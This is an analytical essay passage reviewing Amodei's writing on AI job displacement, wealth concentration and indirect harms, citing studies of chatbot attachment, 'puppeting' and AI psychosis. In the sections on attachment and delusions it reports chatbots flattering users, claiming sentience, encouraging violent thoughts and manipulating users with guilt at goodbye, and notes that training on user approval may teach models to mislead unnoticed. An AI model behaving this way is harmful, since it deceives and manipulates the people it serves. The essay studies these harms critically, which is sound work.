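### Ways to buy time

Amodei's January essay proposes five responses to job displacement, starting with better data. He wants to track changes in jobs in real time, and says governments lack detailed, frequent figures on which firms use AI. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index that shows how people use Claude, by industry, task and place. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used it to distinguish jobs where AI replaces people from jobs where it helps them. But the index can't show who lost a job, and it covers only Anthropic's products. Even better data may not soon reveal how AI affects jobs, since researchers with millions of payroll records still can't separate its effects from those of everything else that changed after 2022.

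Amodei also wants AI companies to steer business customers towards doing more with the same staff, instead of the same with fewer. AI companies have some influence because older firms often need advice on how to use AI. But the customer decides, and the advice works only if the customer can sell more. A software firm can write more software, but an insurer with a fixed number of policyholders doesn't have ten times as many claims to process. He admits that any competitive AI company will have to serve some customers who want to save money.

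Amodei's third proposal is that employers find new roles for staff whose work AI takes over. Later, if companies become enormously rich, they might keep paying people who no longer contribute economically. A start-up that never employed those people would not have to pay them, so it could undercut a firm that did. The proposal also protects people who already have jobs, while the American and French evidence suggests that people who can't get hired are the first to suffer.

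Amodei then says the rich have an obligation to help. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and its staff have pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company will match. These gifts are large, but small compared with the problem. If someone with $600 billion split 80% of it equally among Americans, each would get a one-time payment of about $1,400.

Amodei's last proposal is progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies. He thinks a problem this large will ultimately need governments to act. He tells billionaires that if they don't support a good version of the tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". He doesn't suggest a rate or say exactly what governments should tax.

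Amodei calls all five measures ways to buy time. He hopes AI itself will eventually help restructure markets so that they work for everyone. That hope is uncomfortable to rely on, because the people who own the AI would have the most to lose from restructuring.

### Wage insurance and three levels of unemployment

Amodei's June essay was more specific, proposing wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, training grants and better systems for matching people to jobs. If demand for labour fell permanently, he would add long-term support such as a universal basic income, which taxes on "relevant companies" or capital gains could fund. He also wants AI companies to cover any electricity price rises their data centres cause, as Anthropic has promised to do.

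Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026), published with the essay, ties such measures to the unemployment rate:

| Unemployment | Main proposals | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, tax credits for keeping staff, training grants, easier licensing | Accounts grow too slowly to help soon, and tax credits can prop up weak firms |
| About 10% | Automatic extensions of unemployment insurance, basic payments to people it doesn't cover, rules to slow displacement | Many states' payment systems buckled during the pandemic |
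| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, perhaps through a basic income or public stakes in AI companies, and new taxes on capital, consumption or AI use | Anthropic isn't ready to recommend specific policies |

Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. Under the version in Amodei's footnote, someone who goes from $80,000 to $50,000 would get $30,000 a year, though Anthropic would cap the payments and end them after a time. Wage insurance encourages people to start a new career early instead of holding out for a job like the old one. American evidence suggests that it can pay for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts, but results from Canada and Germany are less encouraging. It suits a temporary shock best, because if AI lowers wages permanently, workers will still be earning less when the payments end.

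The tax credits would reward firms that move workers into substantially different roles when they adopt AI. Anthropic cites Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, who points out that under current American tax law a business can deduct the cost of an AI system immediately but faces many restrictions on deducting the cost of training its workers.

These measures help people who have a job or have just lost one, but do little for a graduate who never gets one. Anthropic proposes basic payments for people entering the workforce who have searched without success, but only once unemployment reaches about 10%. In the American data, the gap for young workers widened while total employment grew, so a cohort could struggle for years before unemployment got that high. Anthropic also tells governments to watch wages and workforce participation, but a separate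 trigger for young people would be better.

The framework is more direct than the January essay about what happens if such measures fail. It warns that tools that tie income to employment could do harm if AI permanently reduces the need for workers. If unemployment reached about 10% and disruption outpaced the economy's ability to adapt, Anthropic would support regulation to manage how quickly AI displaces workers. All firms would have to follow it, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others.

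Anthropic also promised $200 million for research on such policies and $150 million for a fellowship programme for people early in their careers. Fortune (2026) found few details about the $200 million when Anthropic announced it. The research could be valuable, but if the whole $350 million went to direct support, it would give $10,000 each to only 35,000 people.

### From Rockefeller to $3 trillion

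To show how concentrated wealth could become, Amodei starts with John D. Rockefeller, the richest industrialist of America's Gilded Age in the late nineteenth century. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US GDP. With GDP at about $30 trillion, the same share today would be $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion in January. (GDP is a year's output and a fortune is a stock of assets, so this doesn't mean that Musk owned 2% of the country. Amodei says so himself, and uses the ratio only as a benchmark.)

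He then estimates what an AI company might earn. He puts the value of all labour at $60 trillion a year, which must be a worldwide figure because it is twice US GDP. If the company had a 25% share of the market and charged a fifth of what people cost, its revenue would be

$$\$60\text{ trillion} \times 0.25 \times 0.20 = \$3\text{ trillion a year}$$

Amodei imagines the market valuing revenue on this scale at about $30 trillion. Someone who owned 5% of that would have $1.5 trillion.

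The two percentages carry the result. Economists can estimate the world's wage bill reasonably well, but nobody knows what share one company would win or what it could charge. The 25% is also a share of *all* labour, so it assumes either that AI does everyone's work and the company has a quarter of the market, or that AI does half and the company has half of that. The table separates these assumptions:

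| Share of all labour done by AI | Company's share of the AI market | Price compared with human labour | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 20% | $3 trillion |
| 20% | 25% | 20% | $600 billion |
| 20% | 25% | 2% | $60 billion |

The price might well fall that far if several companies sold similar models and competed for customers. But Amodei assumes that customers would buy no more labour at a fifth of the price, though he notes that they almost certainly would buy more. If they bought twice as much, the $3 trillion would become $6 trillion.

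Amodei mentions both a general tax and one aimed at AI companies. His figures imply, though he doesn't say so, that the general tax could raise far more. The people who used to do a quarter of the world's work earned $15 trillion a year. The AI company collects $3 trillion for the same work, so its customers save $12 trillion. Even if a government took all of the company's revenue, it could replace only a fifth of the lost wages. Most of the gain would go to the owners of other businesses and, through lower prices, to shoppers. The United States would need a new tax base anyway, because it taxes wages more heavily than capital. As income shifted from wages to capital, its revenue would shrink as a share of the economy while more people needed support.

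### Gifts, restraint and political power

Amodei also worries about how closely the AI industry and the US government now depend on each other. Spending on data centres accounts for a substantial part of American economic growth, which gives the government a reason to protect the industry. Technology companies, meanwhile, are reluctant to criticise the government.

Amodei advises companies not to take part in this. He says they should argue for good policies whoever is in office, agreeing with an administration when it is right and criticising it when it is wrong. He says Anthropic has tried to be "a policy actor and not a political one", and that people warned him this would bring unfavourable treatment. He answers that the company's valuation rose more than sixfold during the year it spoke out.

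That was weak evidence, because investors were presumably paying for Claude, not for Anthropic's views on regulation. Within weeks, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon made the warnings look much more credible. Amodei's advice may still be right, but other chief executives have now seen that following it can hurt a company.

The advice also does little to reduce a company's power. A firm that lobbies both parties politely and on substance still has far more access to legislators than its users do, as Anthropic's confidential draft bill showed in October. The columnist Dave Karpf asked of the slowdown why the industry should police itself at all, and his question applies here too.

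Philanthropy has a similar weakness. The political theorist Rob Reich has long argued that large-scale giving is an exercise of power, because the donor decides what the public receives and answers to no voter. Amodei praises Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie for feeling that they owed something to society, but many Americans at the time distrusted their gifts. Rockefeller spent three years trying and failing to get a charter for his foundation from Congress, partly because critics feared it would extend his influence. New York State granted one in 1913. Neither the Supreme Court's earlier breakup of his oil company nor the federal income tax introduced that year depended on his generosity.

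Amodei says the rich should give away "both their wealth and their power", but a pledge to give away 80% of one's wealth doesn't cover power, and someone with a trillion dollars would still have $200 billion. Anthropic itself wrote in June that voluntary action can't substitute for a government response that holds every company to the same standard.

Taxes don't rely on goodwill, but they have to be enacted by a political system that Amodei fears the rich will capture. If citizens lose influence as their work is no longer needed, redistribution will be hardest to win when they need it most. That is a reason to pass the tax laws early, with rates that rise automatically as income shifts from wages to capital. Anthropic follows this reasoning for its investment accounts, which it wants to start before any disruption is visible, but it would delay new taxes until unemployment has passed its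 historical peaks.

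## Indirect effects: biology, daily life with AI, and human purpose

Amodei's last category of risk covers what could still go wrong if AI systems do as they are told, no terrorist or dictator gets to use them, and governments share out the wealth AI creates. He expects powerful AI to squeeze a century of scientific and economic progress into a decade, and thinks that even welcome changes could do harm if they come that fast. He calls the category a catchall for "unknown unknowns" and gives three examples to watch for: rapid advances in biology, unhealthy ways of living with AI, and a loss of human purpose.

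Amodei titles this part of the essay "Black seas of infinity" and doesn't explain the phrase. It comes from the opening of H. P. Lovecraft's horror story *The Call of Cthulhu* (1928), whose narrator says we live on "a placid island of ignorance in the midst of black seas of infinity". The narrator fears that scientists will one day piece their findings together, and that people will then go mad or flee into a new dark age. Unlike the narrator, Amodei wants science to go faster, but the phrase suits a danger that can come from discovery itself, even without an enemy.

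Mowshowitz points out that the problem of human purpose stops being an unknown unknown once somebody names it, and he considers it so obvious that it counts as a "Known Known". That is fair, though people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing its form. Someone in 1900 could have predicted that cars would kill pedestrians, but probably wouldn't have guessed that people would rearrange cities around car parks.

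### Longer lives, sharper minds and digital copies

AI might help medicine greatly lengthen human life, and might let people raise their intelligence or radically alter their bodies. Amodei hopes these changes will go well if people make them responsibly. His one concrete fear is that efforts to make people smarter could also make them more unstable or power-seeking.

Mowshowitz thinks this fear sounds more like science fiction than anything prominent people worried about AI have said. He describes it as a fear about longer lives, but Amodei ties it to raised intelligence. Mowshowitz argues that characters in stories who seek an unnatural benefit have to suffer for it, because otherwise there would be no story and because the idea consoles people for growing old and dying. He adds that without such medicine the death rate is 100%. The complaint is awkward for Amodei because he had criticised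 other people for talking about AI in the language of science fiction, and here he mentions the creator of the television series *Black Mirror*.

Mowshowitz is right that a benefit doesn't have to come with a harm. But drugs that act on the brain do sometimes change what people want. Some patients who take dopamine agonists for Parkinson's disease become compulsive gamblers, because the drugs that help them move also act on the brain's reward system. A treatment that sharpened thinking could have similar side effects, so it is reasonable to worry about them.

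Careful trials would catch many of these effects, but AI can't easily speed up the slowest part of a trial. Nobody can observe ten years of a patient's life in less than ten years. Suppose that a side effect takes *d* years to appear and that the number of people who have had the treatment grows by a factor of *g* each year. When the first patients show the effect, the number treated has grown by a factor of

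$$g^{d}$$

If a thousand people start a treatment and the number treated doubles every year, an effect that takes eight years to appear will show up when 256,000 people have had the treatment. If the number quadruples every year, about 65 million will have had it by then. Simulations or early warning signs in the blood could shorten the delay. Otherwise somebody has to hold the treatment back while the evidence comes in, and Amodei doesn't discuss who should do that.

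Longer lives carry a risk even if the medicine has no side effects, because death limits how long anyone can hold power. Spain held free elections less than two years after Francisco Franco died in 1975. A country whose dictator could expect to live to 150 would wait much longer for elections, and the same medicine would keep judges, professors and billionaires in place for decades more. Amodei doesn't mention this risk, although it would have been a better example than the one he chose.

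He also mentions "uploads", human minds that run as software after a detailed enough brain scan. He finds some of the risks disquieting but doesn't say which. One obvious risk is that whoever controlled the computer could copy, pause or delete the person. Another comes from competition. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites the economist Robin Hanson's picture of an economy of uploaded people, in which competitive pressure leaves mostly short-lived copies of a few extremely productive individuals, even if nobody intends it. Uploading is the most speculative of Amodei's examples, and the only one with nothing yet to measure.

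### Attachment to chatbots

More than a billion people already use AI, and Amodei worries that it could harm daily life through "normal business incentives and nominally consensual transactions". He asks whether AI could invent a religion and convert millions of people, whether most people could end up in some way addicted to it, and whether an AI could "puppet" someone by watching their every move and telling them what to do and say. Such a person's life might go well, but it would lack freedom and any pride in their achievements.

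The best experiment on attachment is by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less warm. At its warmest it joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user, and at its coldest it was formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five levels of warmth and had them talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people talked to it only once.

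In the first conversation, users rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people with a warm version were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Among all participants in the four-week trial, 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists associate with dependence. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a warm model leads one extra person to develop this pattern for every 23 users, or one for every 11 if the conversations are also about emotional matters.

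Using a warm model for four weeks had no measurable benefit for people's emotional or social health. Attachment was strongest at a moderately warm setting, 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the researchers place the typical model released in 2025 at about 0.28. So developers who made their models somewhat friendlier would move them closer to the setting that creates the most attachment.

Wanting something more and liking it less for a month is far from addiction. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games were more habit-forming than the AI companion.

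Longer and heavier use seems to have worse effects, but the evidence is weaker. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it most ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they scored on these measures at the start. However, the researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation, not the amount, so people who were becoming lonely for other reasons may have talked to it more. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the results can't show how they would have fared without one.

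In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Users who stayed heavily engaged reported lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. The links were small, and nearly two-thirds of the original group had dropped out. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people in the same survey as the later chatbot use, so they can't tell whether using the chatbot reduced time with friends or people used it because they were already seeing friends less.

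Together these studies suggest that current chatbots make a minority of users somewhat dependent, with little benefit to them. They don't come close to showing that most people become addicted. But the two trials used models far weaker than those of late 2026, and even further from the powerful AI Amodei has in mind, so the mild results are only limited reassurance.

### Letting Claude decide

Anthropic has direct evidence about puppeting. In the same month as Amodei's essay, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) published *Who's in Charge*, an analysis of 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Claude did the sorting so that no employee had to read private conversations.

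| What the user hands over | A severe case | Share of conversations with severe potential | Share with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Moral judgement | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves decisions to Claude in many parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

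The last column also counts moderate cases. The rates vary widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which makes up about 40% of Claude's use.

Some of the cases closely resemble what Amodei imagines. Claude wrote complete romantic messages, including the emojis, and told users to wait three or four hours before sending them. The users sent these messages almost unchanged and came straight back for the next one. A few regretted it later and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Other users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first.

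Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day in which it could seriously distort someone's beliefs. How many *people* that affects is unclear, because Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation on its own. If the risk were the same in every conversation, someone who had one a day for a year would have a

$$1 - (1 - 0.00076)^{365} \approx 24\%$$

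chance of at least one severe case. In reality the cases probably cluster among people in distress, so they would affect far fewer people, and those people far more often.

The sorting is also imprecise. In tests, more than 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and two random ratings would be that close 62.5% of the time. The study covers only Claude, so it can't show whether other chatbots do better or worse.

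Its most worrying result is that conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief did too, presumably because the user didn't know it was false. Ratings were well below average when people had let Claude act for them and shown signs of regret. A company that trains its model on users' immediate approval could therefore be training it to mislead them in ways they don't notice. When the researchers tested a model of the kind developers use to score answers in training, it neither strongly rewarded nor strongly discouraged such behaviour.

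The problem may also be growing. Among more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, but users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### Delusions and new religions

Doctors and journalists use "AI psychosis" for cases in which delusions begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use. It is not an established diagnosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that the evidence so far can't show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

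*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the complete logs of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them, a total of 391,562 messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive agreement, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. The logs show in detail how such conversations go, but not how common they are. All 19 people showed signs of delusion, and the study had no healthy users for comparison, so some of the flattery may be common to all users.

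A hospital study gives a rough idea of how often psychosis worsens with chatbot use. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 such cases, or about one in 7,700 patients. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, but 25 had taken psychiatric medication before. The chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms in 18 cases and to set off new ones in a previously healthy person in only 3.

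The true number is probably higher, because a case counted only if a clinician recorded that the patient used a chatbot. Even so, the pattern suggests that today's chatbots mostly endanger people who are already vulnerable. Bergson and colleagues note that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for its flattery, in May 2024. Many more people were also using chatbots by then.

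One user in Moore's study tried to found a church and wrote at length as its prophet. This is a small version of the new religion Amodei imagines, though the chatbot had no plan to convert anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* explains why a larger version could be worse than past cults. Kulveit and colleagues describe ideas as spreading from person to person, sometimes by helping their hosts and sometimes by exploiting them. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, which limited how harmful it could become. If AI systems can keep an ideology alive and pass it on, it no longer needs healthy human followers. AI could also try out new versions of an idea much faster than people can learn to resist them.

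### What mathematicians have left to do

Amodei worries least about human purpose, which he considers a matter of attitude. He argues that people don't need to be the best in the world at something to find meaning in it, and that they can live for stories and projects they love. In his view, society only has to break the link between producing economic value and feeling worthwhile, though he accepts that it might handle this badly.

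Mathematics is a good test of this, because AI has now proved famous theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and few people take up pure mathematics for the money. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by racing to solve famous problems as a benchmark. At a congress in July, Terence Tao had already discussed why mathematicians need to start asking philosophical questions about their field's goals and values (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026).

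The medallists partly support Amodei. If mathematicians want to understand, a machine's proof takes nothing away, since they can still study it. Nearly all of them have also spent their careers knowing that somebody else was better. But the medallists blame the companies' conduct for the harm, whereas Amodei thinks the solution is for everyone else to change their attitude. His own company, Anthropic, contributes to the problem they describe. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP in November and lists Claude as an author of mathematical work, while thousands of mathematicians have signed a declaration that reserves credit for humans.

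Younger mathematicians have more to lose. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so a later survey might have found more pessimism. But worried people may have been more likely to respond.

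The survey measures careers, and someone can love mathematics while expecting never to get a job in it. That difference makes Amodei's link hard to break, because most people can't spend ten years on a project they love unless someone pays them. Universities pay mathematicians partly because they can do what nobody else can. Chess players kept their purpose after computers overtook them, but they can earn money from spectators, which few mathematicians could do by proving theorems.

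Baker (2026), an established mathematician, is more cheerful in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*. He calls AI a fantastic tool for him "at this stage in my career" and has used it to prove new theorems, write software and proofread exams. But he also wants mathematicians to ask what they must protect before it is irreversibly destroyed. In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu, a student who grew up going to mathematics camps every summer, suggests protecting the struggle with hard problems, because that is how students learn to think. She asks how universities can preserve it when students can hand the thinking to a machine and get interesting results sooner.

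Answering her question would require universities to decide what students must do without AI, and funders to decide whether to pay for human understanding when a proof is already available. A change of attitude won't be enough. If these institutions support human mathematics, Amodei could well be right that people will go on finding meaning in it. Otherwise, the subject might keep its amateurs but lose the people who can teach them.

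### A cure that has to work first

Amodei offers two remedies for these indirect effects as a whole. One is to give AI models a better character, for instance by improving Claude's constitution, so that they act in users' long-term interests in a way that thoughtful people would endorse. The other is to use AI to anticipate and prevent the problems. He thinks this can work only if people can trust the AI not to kill them, it is not the tool of an oppressive government, and it is "genuinely working on our behalf".

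The first two conditions require solutions to the dangers he discusses earlier in the essay. His own example of daily life casts doubt on the third. People can't rely on a model to warn them about flattery if business incentives have led it to flatter them. Imperfect AI can still help if people check its work, as when Sharma and colleagues used Claude to find harmful conversations with Claude and compared a sample of its ratings with human ones. But that is a much more modest task than foreseeing how a civilisation might go wrong.

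Better character may not stop an AI from puppeting someone, because the AI could do so with excellent intentions. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei has reinvented Scott Alexander's story of the "whispering earring". The magic earring always gives the right advice, and its wearers live happy, successful lives while the thinking parts of their brains waste away. Sharma and colleagues likewise warn that an AI that replaces a user's values with its own can disempower them, even if it means well. To avoid this, a model would sometimes have to hold back good advice and instead help people work out what they want. Many users would find that annoying, and could switch to a chatbot that just told them what to do.

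Kulveit and his co-authors disagree most with Amodei on this point. (Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the Claude study.) They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because they can't run without them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and ideas need people to believe them. They expect that as AI takes over these roles, institutions will lose their reasons to respond to what people want, and any company or country that keeps humans in charge at a cost will be at a competitive disadvantage. This could happen even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks, so they conclude that aligning individual AI systems is not enough.

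"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes measuring how much influence people are losing, limiting what AI may own or decide, taxing AI revenues, and making democratic processes faster and more representative. It also acknowledges weaknesses in these proposals. Limits on AI give up some of its benefits, so companies and countries have a reason to evade them. People who lose their jobs to AI and live on state support come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. The paper says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this loss of influence.

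Their theory is also hard to test because the losses it describes might take decades. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while humans gradually lose power. That assumption is questionable because AI development needs chip factories, power grids and functioning courts, which a society that was falling apart might not be able to maintain.

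For chatbots, though, the evidence already favours an explanation based on incentives. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation, such as guilt, when users tried to say goodbye. The tactics kept people talking longer. Improving Claude's character doesn't change those apps, and Amodei himself argues elsewhere in the essay that careful companies can't protect the public from careless ones. He asks for laws on autonomy risks and taxes on concentrated wealth, but he doesn't ask for any law here.

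Other people have started to use the law anyway. Moore and colleagues report that in November 2025 campaigners filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms including addiction, delusions and suicide. The next month, 42 state attorneys general demanded that chatbot developers reduce the harm from sycophantic and delusional outputs. Character.AI announced it would stop offering open-ended role-play to users under 18. The disclosure laws that Amodei supports don't help much, because they define a catastrophic risk by the harm a single incident could do, which excludes small harms spread across many people, such as a chatbot making ten million people slightly lonelier.

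A modest rule could extend disclosure to this kind of harm. Developers could regularly publish figures on dependence and lost judgement, as Anthropic once did voluntarily, using methods that outsiders can apply to every chatbot. Sharma and colleagues have already made their prompts public. Developers could also ask users what they think of a model after a month, not just after a conversation. In Kirk's trial, people gradually came to like the colder models more, so a company might not have to choose between its users' interests and their approval.

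None of this would prepare anyone for dangers that nobody has imagined. The most general protection against those is time to notice what is going wrong and correct it. Slower progress would, for example, give doctors longer to see what a new treatment does before millions of people have taken it. In January Amodei blamed the speed of change for much of this category of risk, but he did not propose slower progress as a remedy for it. He wanted only a slight slowdown at the time, to let democracies build AI more carefully. He went further in September because of rogue agents and AI that builds its own successors.
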